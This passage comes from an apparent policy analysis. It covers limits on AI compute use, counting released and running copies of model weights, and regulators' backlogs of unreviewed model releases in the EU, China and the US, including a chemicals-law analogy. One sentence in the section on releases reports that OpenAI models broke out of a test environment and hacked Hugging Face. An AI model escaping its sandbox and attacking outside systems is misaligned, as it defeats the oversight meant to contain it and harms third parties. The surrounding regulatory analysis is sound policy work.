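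Auditors often can't tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal would enforce the safety share by requiring companies to publish the code and results from that 25 percent, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Under the proposal, the share would start at about 5 percent, in case companies found a way around the rule.

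The customer share has loopholes too. A company could sell computing power to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data. The proposal would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check compliance.

These rules limit the share of a company's computing power rather than the total amount. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Five percent of that is 85,000, which at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 10^27 operations in a year, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model.

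The 5 percent limit also restrains capabilities research less as the company's computing power grows. Suppose the rule cuts a company's spending on capabilities from half its computing power to 5 percent. If its total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for the world, 5 percent of the new total will equal half of the original total after ln 10 / ln 2.6 = 2.4 years. If safety research also helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, as the proposal assumes, the company is back where it started after 1.7 years. The proposal would let the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, which could fix the problem if the government acted quickly enough.

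Requiring a company to use 100 percent of its chips to serve customers would amount to a pause, since it would have none left for training. The company could still stockpile data before the rule began, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Its chips would also keep accumulating, so if the rule were lifted, more of them would be available for training than when it began. Plan A has this same weakness.

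The AI Futures Project also objects that fixed shares delay progress mostly early on, while models are relatively weak. It most wants to slow down late in an intelligence explosion. An alternative is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but a large effect when progress is fast, because the old model is far behind.

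Any limit on use covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then apply the results in a permitted run on monitored chips. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so to stop AI systems from doing such research, inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster.

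### Yearly allowances

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes yearly allowances for running models, with training exempt. The proposal is meant to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete, rather than prevent catastrophes. It is based on carbon markets, in which a government issues permits to pollute and companies trade them.

Despite its name, the scheme doesn't cap the total. Each company's allowance is

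A = O × B × C

O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the energy used per operation, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that needs E units of energy per operation can perform A/E operations. If it matches the benchmark, it can perform as many operations as before. If it uses 20 percent less energy than the benchmark, it can perform 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. It can sell the allowance for the extra operations or perform them, and performing them raises O and therefore its future allowance. The benchmark gets stricter over time, but a growing industry can still perform more operations every year.

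Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform fewer operations under their scheme. In their model, a company trades off better performance against a cost of a per operation, and its best choice without the scheme is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly more computation improves performance. With the scheme, every operation also uses up a permit that the company could have sold at price b, so a + b replaces a. If k = 1 and both a and b are 0.01, usage falls from 10 units to 7.1.

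The size of the allowance does not affect the result. All of the reduction comes from the permit price, as it would under a tax, and the model takes that price as given. In a real market, a government that issued too many permits would drive the price toward zero, and the reduction would disappear.

Companies could also save unused allowances for later years. The proof covers a single year and leaves this out, but saving changes what a cap limits. Suppose a government did issue a fixed 100 units a year:

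| Year | Allowance | Used | Saved at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 100 | 220 | 0 |

In the fourth year the company uses more than twice the yearly allowance without breaking any rule. Its savings are a stock that grows with each new allowance, shrinks with use and can't fall below zero. After t years it can therefore have used at most 100 × t units. Because the company can save unused allowances, the yearly cap limits its running total but sets no separate limit for any single year.

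That limit still rises by 100 each year. To make it an absolute limit, the government would have to issue fewer allowances each year. If it cut the number by 10 percent each year, the total ever issued would never exceed 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 units.

Saving allowances makes sense for carbon dioxide because the harm depends mostly on total emissions. It is riskier for AI if the danger comes from using a lot of computing at once. If a government extended the allowances to training, a developer could save ten yearly allowances of 10^25 operations for a single run of 10^26, or buy nine competitors' allowances and start immediately. A safety regulator would need to limit how many allowances anyone may hold and set a separate limit for each model.

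## Counting released and running copies of model weights

A regulator who wanted to limit model weights would first have to decide what to count. Suppose a developer publishes one model. Ten thousand people download it, 200 of them publish modified versions, and hosting companies run 50 copies of the original at once. The count is 1 if the regulator counts original models, 200 if it counts published modifications, more than 10,000 if it counts all copies, and 50 if it counts only the copies that hosting companies are running.

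| Unit | Who could count it | How accurately | What removes a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct models released | Hosting sites, researchers | Well for prominent models | Withdrawal by the developer, which leaves the copies in place |
| Modified descendants | Hosting sites, if uploaders name the parent model | Partly | Withdrawal, with the same weakness |
| Stored copies | The developer, until publication | Well before publication, hardly at all afterwards | Deletion, which is hard to confirm |
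| Copies running at once | Whoever operates the chips | Well from inside, roughly from outside | Switching them off, which the operator can soon reverse |

The EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the American Diffusion Rule all deal with models, but none caps the number of copies. MIRI's treaty draft lets people keep using existing models.

### Models and their descendants

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, a website that hosts the files. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found 1.88 million public models in the site's own records from June 2020 to August 2025. More than half had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together these accounted for 2.4 percent of all downloads.

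Researchers can also count just the models that matter to a regulator, such as those above some level of training compute, but they still miss many. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. It says the true number could easily be four times as high for levels well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP.

Many of the 1.88 million are versions of other models. People *quantize* a model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. They fine-tune it on their own data, or publish an *adapter*, a small file of changes that is useless without the original. Some merge two models into one, which then descends from both. Anyone counting a model's descendants has to decide which of these qualify. A safety regulator would probably treat a quantized version as another copy because it does nearly everything the original does,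 but a fine-tuned version may have skills that the original lacked.

Nobody has a complete record of which models were made from which others. Hugging Face's records often leave this out, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to help fill in such details for 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for half of all downloads.

From the available figures, descendants appear to be a large and growing part of the total. Quantized models' share of downloads in that sample rose from 3.8 percent in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads across the site. If people download an original 100 times and a quantized version 300 times, the original's developer has either 100 downloads or 400, depending on whether descendants count. Longpre and colleagues consider both ways of counting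 valid and use them for different purposes.

### Why downloads are not copies

Each download creates a file on somebody's computer, so one might estimate the stock of copies by adding up downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion of them. But the same number of downloads can leave very different numbers of copies:

| Event | Downloads in a year | Copies at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| A test server fetches a model every night and deletes it in the morning | 365 | 0 |
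| A company downloads a model once and installs it on 500 servers | 1 | 500 |
| A hobbyist downloads a model and passes it to 20 friends | 1 | 21 |

The first kind of event is common. vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M during testing, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by counting at most one download per user per day. For some analyses they also ignore downloads of models more than a year old, because so much of that traffic is automated. Leaving out older models makes sense for measuring popularity, but a regulator couldn't do the same, since a three-year-old copy still works.

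Mirrors and private sharing cause the opposite error. Going by their names, at least five of the ten most downloaded models released in the year to August 2025 were archives or repackaged versions of somebody else's model. One was an archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Hugging Face's records include these copies, but not those that people put on other websites, office networks or portable drives.

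The records also don't accurately measure outflow. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected the data. If a developer withdraws a model, later counts omit all its past downloads, even though everyone who has the files keeps them. Longpre and colleagues call downloads at best a proxy for use, better suited to showing trends and relative popularity than precise figures.

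### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It illustrates how little a government can find out about copies, even in a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report found that these models are widespread in the American economy but that their use is difficult to track.

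OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to different companies' models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" how common the models are, because a company that runs one on its own machines doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records.

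The figure may also be too high as a share of all American use. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter data in their own study because they found its users and selection of models limited, and its figures skewed toward models that people can't reach through another service. They also cite research from 2025 in which closed models had 80 percent of usage. So the 60 percent describes OpenRouter's customers, and it's hard to say whether it is too high or too low for everyone else.

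Three companies told the committees, when questioned, that they use Chinese models. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and DoorDash runs several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The companies said they chose these models for performance, speed, flexibility and cost. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company buys access over the internet.

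The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report also warns that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Deleting a file takes seconds, but a company has to find every product that relies on the model, then choose and test a replacement. Even if every American company removed the models, anyone could still get the weights.

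Officials have reason to act early because removal is slow, and the warning-time formula gives how early. If use of a model doubles every year and officials need three years to reverse that growth, they have to start when use is at 2^(−3), or an eighth, of the level they can accept. Both figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. DoorDash checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so an inspector could use hashes to find exact copies of Kimi K2.5 on a company's servers. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so hashes wouldn't identify Anysphere's model, and the inspector would have to rely on Anysphere to say what it was built from.

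Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the security risks, since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted. He thinks the bigger danger is that American developers may lose business to Chinese models that are good enough and much cheaper.

### Limits before and after publication

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it holds all the copies, and a regulator can forbid it to make more. After publication, anyone who has the weights can copy them without permission. To enforce a cap of 10,000 copies, officials would have to detect any extra copy, find its owner and get it deleted, and the owner could have kept another copy offline. The only workable limit is therefore on whether the weights are published at all.

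Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, require people to accept conditions or give their details before downloading. The developer then has a list of the people who downloaded the files from its own page, but not of those who got them from someone else. A repackaged version of a small Llama model was among the ten most downloaded models in the year to August 2025.

The case for open release is strong for most models. A company can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, adapt it and keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. In a July letter to DoorDash, the committee chairs acknowledged these benefits, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and called for stronger American open-weight alternatives. They didn't want American companies and cyber defenders to have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and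 cheap Chinese ones.

Open release also lets more people take part in development. Companies' share of Hugging Face downloads fell from 69 percent up to 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated users rose from 17 to 39 percent. Supporters add that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws. That benefit has shrunk because developers reveal less about how they made their models. Models with available training data fell from 79 percent of downloads up to 2022 to about 40 percent in 2025.

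The case for limits is that releasing model weights cannot be undone. If someone discovers that a closed model can help with serious cyberattacks, its developer can block those requests or take the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies that others hold, and users can train away the model's safeguards. Dangerous skills do spread through open-weight models, though with a delay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

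That gap limits what one country can achieve. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing, people could still download Chinese models about half a year behind the frontier, and American companies would have more reason to use them. An agreement that included China would avoid this problem.

A rule could also exempt most open releases. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with no more than about 406 million parameters, while the open-weight model Kimi K2 has a trillion. If only the most capable models are dangerous to publish, a regulator needs to examine only a few releases a year before publication and can ignore hundreds of thousands of others.

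### Copies of closed models

A developer that keeps its weights private can count the copies. It knows which servers store the files and which clusters have loaded them, and it can log each new copy and each deletion. An auditor with access to those systems could check the log.

Keeping the number small is standard security advice. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, recommended in 2024 that developers centralize all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose each site that holds a copy has a 1 percent chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. With n sites, the chance that at least one copy escapes is

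1 − 0.99^n

If each site holding the weights has an independent 1 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with 10 sites and about 39 percent with 50. One theft may be enough to make the model public, so the chance of any theft matters more than the number of copies stolen.

Developers have commercial reasons to ignore this advice, because they serve customers from data centers on several continents and through more than one cloud company. A cap on sites would make service slower and more vulnerable to breakdowns. A cap on copies within one well-guarded site would improve security much less than a cap on sites, since a thief who gets in needs to steal only one copy.

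An inventory wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model, but outgoing traffic might. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If an operator limited unexplained outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, sending the file out would take 100 days. This limit only works if the thief can't carry the weights out on a drive.

The US government briefly planned, under the Diffusion Rule, to require licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not limit the number of copies, and it exempted published weights. A developer would therefore have needed a license to send one copy to a company in China, but could have published the same weights without one.

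The exemption for published weights looks inconsistent, but a license requirement can't keep anyone from getting weights that are already public, and the government didn't want to discourage open release of less advanced models. The exemption mattered little as long as companies preferred to keep their best models private. If a company had published a model above the threshold, the rule could not have stopped it. BIS never enforced the control and repealed it along with the chip caps.

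### Estimating how many copies are running

Stored weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips. For harms that depend on how much work AI systems do, such as large numbers of automated cyberattacks, the number of running copies is more relevant than the number of files. Outsiders can estimate it from hardware:

running copies = chips available for running models ÷ chips needed per copy

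The 1,000-gigabyte model above would fit on 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, with some left over for the data it uses while running. A company with 100,000 H100s could therefore run at most 6,250 copies at once.

But a copy is a poor measure of work, because chips process many users' requests together. One loaded copy can serve hundreds of sessions, and an operator can spread it over more chips to make it serve more. It makes more sense to count sessions. For AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf does this directly. As NVIDIA describes it, the benchmark replays recorded programming tasks and measures how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model:

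| Chip | Agents per chip | Agents on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.4 | 14,000 |
| GB300 | 57.5 | 575,000 |

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, apply the same approach to the whole world. They work out how many GB300s manufacturers could build from projected 2025–2027 shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, then multiply by the number of agents per chip. If all that hardware ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could support about 1.9 billion agents at once, which implies about 33 million GB300s at 57.5 agents per chip.

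With the most capable models, the same chips could support only tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Li and Bye say these would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so their range corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents, or one to five per chip. The number of running agents therefore depends at least as much on which model people choose as on how many chips they have, and a company could raise its count more than tenfold by switching to a model that needs less compute.

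These figures describe what the hardware could do. Owners will use some of the chips for training, other chips will sit idle or wait for data centers, and demand may be too low for so many agents.

The conversion from chips to agents is also uncertain. According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index behind Epoch AI's estimates of agent capacity rates a GB300 at eight times an H200. In the benchmark, the GB300 served 41 times as many agents as the H200. The index and the benchmark measure different workloads, and the benchmark counts only agents that get their answers fast enough, which probably lowers the H200's count more. When Epoch checked its index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

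Better software could close some of that gap, and the number of agents would then rise without any new chips, so a hardware registry wouldn't show the increase.

Officials enforcing a cap on running agents would also have little warning time. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1), which means it doubled every five and a half months. At that rate, if officials need six months to respond and want to allow for counting only half of the running agents, they have to start responding when the count reaches 23 percent of the limit (0.5 × 4.6^(−0.5)).

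Growth should slow somewhat. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the stock grew 4.6-fold. If additions keep growing more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth rate has to fall toward theirs. Gains between chip generations are also shrinking. Epoch expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to handle about 2.2 times as much agent work per chip as the GB300.

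The number of running copies is the only weight count that is easy to reduce, because an operator can switch copies off at once. The operator can switch them back on almost as fast, so an annual inspection would be useless and a regulator would need to measure continuously. Aguirre's speed limit for clusters avoids counting copies, but it would still let the total grow with the number of clusters.

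### Counting users instead

One trigger in the EU AI Act measures how widely a model has spread by counting its users. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating models below the compute threshold, and one is high impact on the EU's market because of the model's reach. The Commission must presume such an impact once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion.

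Reaching 10,000 isn't decisive by itself, since the Commission considers other criteria too, and the Act sets no maximum number of users. Read literally, the test also gives odd results. A cloud company with 10,000 business customers in the EU might meet it just by offering them a model, even if none of them tried it. But an open-weight model would have zero registered users if 50,000 businesses downloaded it without registering anywhere.

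Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose a better measure. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and they suggest the following procedure:

1. Every company that offers models through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) counts its users each month. A user is someone who sends a model more than a set number of requests.
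2. Companies with more than some thousands of users report their figures for each model. The study expects this to cover hundreds of companies.
3. The regulator adds up the figures for each model across companies.
4. If the total passes a trigger, probably in the millions, reach becomes a reason to consider the model a systemic risk.

Unlike cumulative training compute, the number of running copies can go down. As people move to newer models, the count for an older one drops below the trigger without anyone having to prove they deleted a file.

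The study rejects Hugging Face downloads as a measure because they don't show how many people use a model in a given month, or how many of them are in the EU. It also rejects surveys, since most people who use a chatbot can't say which model or version they are using. Only the companies that offer the models have good figures, so the scheme depends on honest reporting. The study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

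A single API customer may be a company whose own app has a million users, so Röttger and colleagues have that company report too. They expect the resulting double counting of people who use several companies' apps to be negligible. They leave out individuals who run a model at home because they expect too few of them to matter when the trigger is in the millions.

That omission is reasonable for the harm they worry about, which is biased models slowly influencing what millions of people believe. They write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". A regulator concerned with cyberattacks or biological weapons would learn almost nothing from the number of users, because someone who runs a dangerous model in a basement adds at most one to it.

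Exempting small hosts could make the total too low even for its intended purpose. Suppose the trigger is 5 million users and companies with fewer than 5,000 users don't have to report. An open-weight model has 3 million users on its developer's app, 1.5 million at a large cloud company and 3,000 at each of 400 small hosts. It has 5.7 million users in all, but the regulator counts only 4.5 million and does nothing. A closed model with the same number of users, all on its developer's own app, would exceed the trigger.

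## Releases that nobody has reviewed

Unreviewed releases are the one AI stock that a regulator can reduce by its own work, because each review it completes removes one model from the backlog. It can't wear out other people's chips or delete weights that strangers have downloaded. The size of the backlog depends first on some definitions.

### What goes on the list

Whether a model has been released depends on what "release" means. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, for a small group of vetted institutions. In June it gave access to another 150 organizations in 15 countries, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) still described the model as not yet released. Mythos was released in April if a release only requires that someone outside the company can use the model, but it was still unreleased in June if anyone must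 be able to buy access.

Both definitions exclude a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. A company could therefore have no backlog of unreviewed releases and still have a dangerous model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that enforcement was unclear in this case because the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before release.

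The term "review" is no clearer. Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) that the UK's AI institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 only in September. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that this was five months after the model's announcement, whereas ENISA could test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch. So for part of 2026, the UK institute had tested Mythos but ENISA had not. A law would have to specify whose review counts, and whether the review ends when testers get access, when they finish or when somebody issues a verdict.

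ENISA didn't get access to the newer Mythos 5.1. If a review of version 5 also covers 5.1, the backlog is zero once ENISA finishes. If it doesn't, one model is still waiting. The choice of unit can change the count far more than this. Suppose ten developers each launch one model, update it four times during the year and sell it in six products:

| Unit of review | Additions in a year |
|---|---|
| Model | 10 |
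| Version (the original and four updates) | 50 |
| Product | 60 |
| Each version in each product | 300 |

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Take an invented regulator that starts with 20 unreviewed models. Developers release 30 a year and assessors review 12, so the backlog grows by 18 a year:

backlog after t years = 20 + (30 − 12) × t

The number of unreviewed models reaches a trigger of 30 after 10 ÷ 18 of a year, or 6.7 months. It reaches a limit of 50 after 30 ÷ 18 years, or 20 months. From then on, developers can release only 12 models a year instead of 30.

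| Reviews a year | Time to the trigger | Time to the limit | Releases allowed a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.7 months | 20 months | 12 |
| 18 | 10 months | 2.5 years | 18 |
| 24 | 20 months | 5 years | 24 |
| 30 | Never | Never | No restriction |

The trigger gives the regulator about 13 months to add capacity before the backlog reaches the limit. If the regulator needs a year to recruit and train enough assessors for 30 reviews a year, the backlog stops growing at 48, just below the limit. If it needs 18 months, developers spend almost five months under restriction.

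Reviewing models in order of arrival works badly once the backlog is large. If 50 models are waiting and assessors complete 12 reviews a year, a new release waits about 4.2 years (50 ÷ 12), by which time hardly anyone will be using it.

Fast turnover also helps, because a developer may withdraw a model before it is reviewed. If developers withdraw a third of unreviewed models each year, the backlog approaches 18 ÷ ⅓ = 54 and takes more than six years to reach the limit. If they withdraw half each year, it levels off at 36, below the limit. But withdrawal really removes only closed models from the backlog, since people keep their copies of published weights.

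### Europe's backlog

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period created an initial backlog of perhaps 30 models above the EU's compute threshold, depending on how many were on sale in Europe.

The two-year delay matters less than it seems to, because developers will have withdrawn many of those models by August 2027, though open-weight models will still be available. A developer could also argue that a heavily updated model from July 2025 still has until 2027 to comply, since the Commission doesn't consider a model new when its original developer trains it further.

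Developers evaluate their newer models themselves and don't need anyone's approval to release them, although the Commission has been able to intervene since August 2026.

So far, the AI Office has mostly examined documents. In its formal requests in August, it asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission was still going through the replies in October, the news site Arab48 reported. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have announced a completed one. ENISA's tests come closest to a European review, and they concern cybersecurity.

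The AI Office is also still working out what a thorough review would involve. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get the same access as employees for an extended period. Its questions include what these evaluators may see, how long they should stay and when a developer may redact their findings. An earlier workshop led to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which covers who is qualified and independent enough to do the work. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission hasn't yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice instead.

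Other reports of the evaluation unit's size differ slightly from Stan's figure of 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37 and adds that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Uuk's newsletter gives about 40. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people added to the AI Office, who may be the same team. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the whole office has about 145 employees, around 35 of whom supervise the most capable models, and the job will probably need more than 150. EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

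How many reviews 36 people can do depends on how thorough the reviews are. Half of them, working only on reviews, could finish 18 a year if each took four people three months (one person-year), or four or five a year if each took eight people six months (four person-years). With tens of models expected to cross the threshold, the unit could probably keep up if the reviews were short, but would have to leave out most models if they were long.

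### China's registration of AI services

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. The regulator calls the procedure a filing, but ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) describes it as mandatory, and companies generally wait for it before opening a service to the public. The rules don't cover systems that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so this count also leaves out in-house models.

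The procedure has two tracks. The national regulator handles services. Applications that merely call on a model already on file go through a simpler registration with local authorities. Apps already online must display the name and filing number of the model behind them. The totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026):

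| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the number of registered services is not a count of models or companies, because one model can support many applications and one company can file several services.

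At its September–October pace, China's national regulator would clear about 800 services a year, so a state with enough reviewers can review releases in large numbers. But these reviews serve a different purpose from those that concern safety researchers. The rules cover security and data protection, and also require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid banned content. The Chinese figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast anyone could test hundreds of models for their ability to hack power stations.

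The published totals also count only finished filings. The regulator's announcements don't include the number of applications still waiting, which is the important number for a backlog.

### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review in June 2026. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory license or preclearance.

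Outsiders cannot calculate an American backlog of unreviewed releases. The White House's testing framework was finished by early August but remains confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted Astra. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google* quotes the White House as saying, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

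In practice, developers may have less choice than "voluntary" implies, because seeing a competitor's models shut down or restricted gives them good reason to volunteer. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout.

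A second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it and that it is voluntary too. It has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the White House announced dates, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the later date to review compliance.

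These auditors will check a company's controls rather than each model it releases. A good audit could reduce the risk from all of a company's models, including those it uses only in-house, which a count of releases misses. But it would not remove a model from the backlog of unreviewed releases unless a regulator decided that a clean audit covers everything the company releases that year.

| Arrangement | What is examined | Must a release wait for approval? |
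|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk models, mainly by their developers | No |
| Chinese registration | Public services that can sway opinion | Yes, in practice |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | No |
| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | No |

### Sixty-two thousand chemicals

The United States has had a backlog like this before. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to review each new chemical before anyone produced it. About 62,000 chemicals already in use went onto an inventory and stayed on the market without review.

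The law gave the EPA no deadline for examining the 62,000 existing chemicals. To order tests on a chemical, the agency usually had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which is hard without tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000, or about 0.3 percent, and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. The EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option.

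Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Before then, a company could start producing a new chemical if 90 days passed and the EPA did nothing. Now the EPA has to make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. It must also sort existing chemicals by priority and keep at least 20 high-priority evaluations going at a time, each with a three-year deadline that can be extended by six months. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" test, made it easier for the agency to order new data and let it charge larger fees.

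If the EPA runs twenty evaluations at a time and each takes three years, it finishes fewer than seven a year. At that rate, it would need more than 9,000 years to evaluate 62,000 chemicals, so the order of evaluation matters more than the total. The EPA also found, when it asked companies in the late 2010s which chemicals they still made or imported, that fewer than half of the roughly 86,000 then on its inventory were in active use.

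The EPA didn't have enough staff to carry out its stricter duties. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the agency had met the deadline for only one of its first ten evaluations of existing chemicals. It had finished less than 10 percent of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. The auditors partly blamed gaps in workforce planning.

The main lesson of the chemicals law for AI is that regulators shouldn't admit existing products without setting a date for dealing with them. The EU has set a date, August 2027, by which older models must comply, but a developer meeting its own duties isn't the same as somebody else reviewing the model. Existing products should be easier for AI regulators than for the EPA, because most closed models disappear within a few years, while a chemical can stay in use for decades. New products are harder, because a developer can produce a more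 capable version in less time than the EPA takes to review one chemical.

### Reviews that take an afternoon

A limit on the backlog gives developers and the regulator a reason to keep reviews short, because developers want to release and the regulator wants its count to fall. With no agreed standard, it is hard to tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that companies still partly define key terms, such as "frontier" and "safety", in the rules the AI Office enforces. She wants developers to publish choices such as when they stopped testing, in a format that allows comparison.

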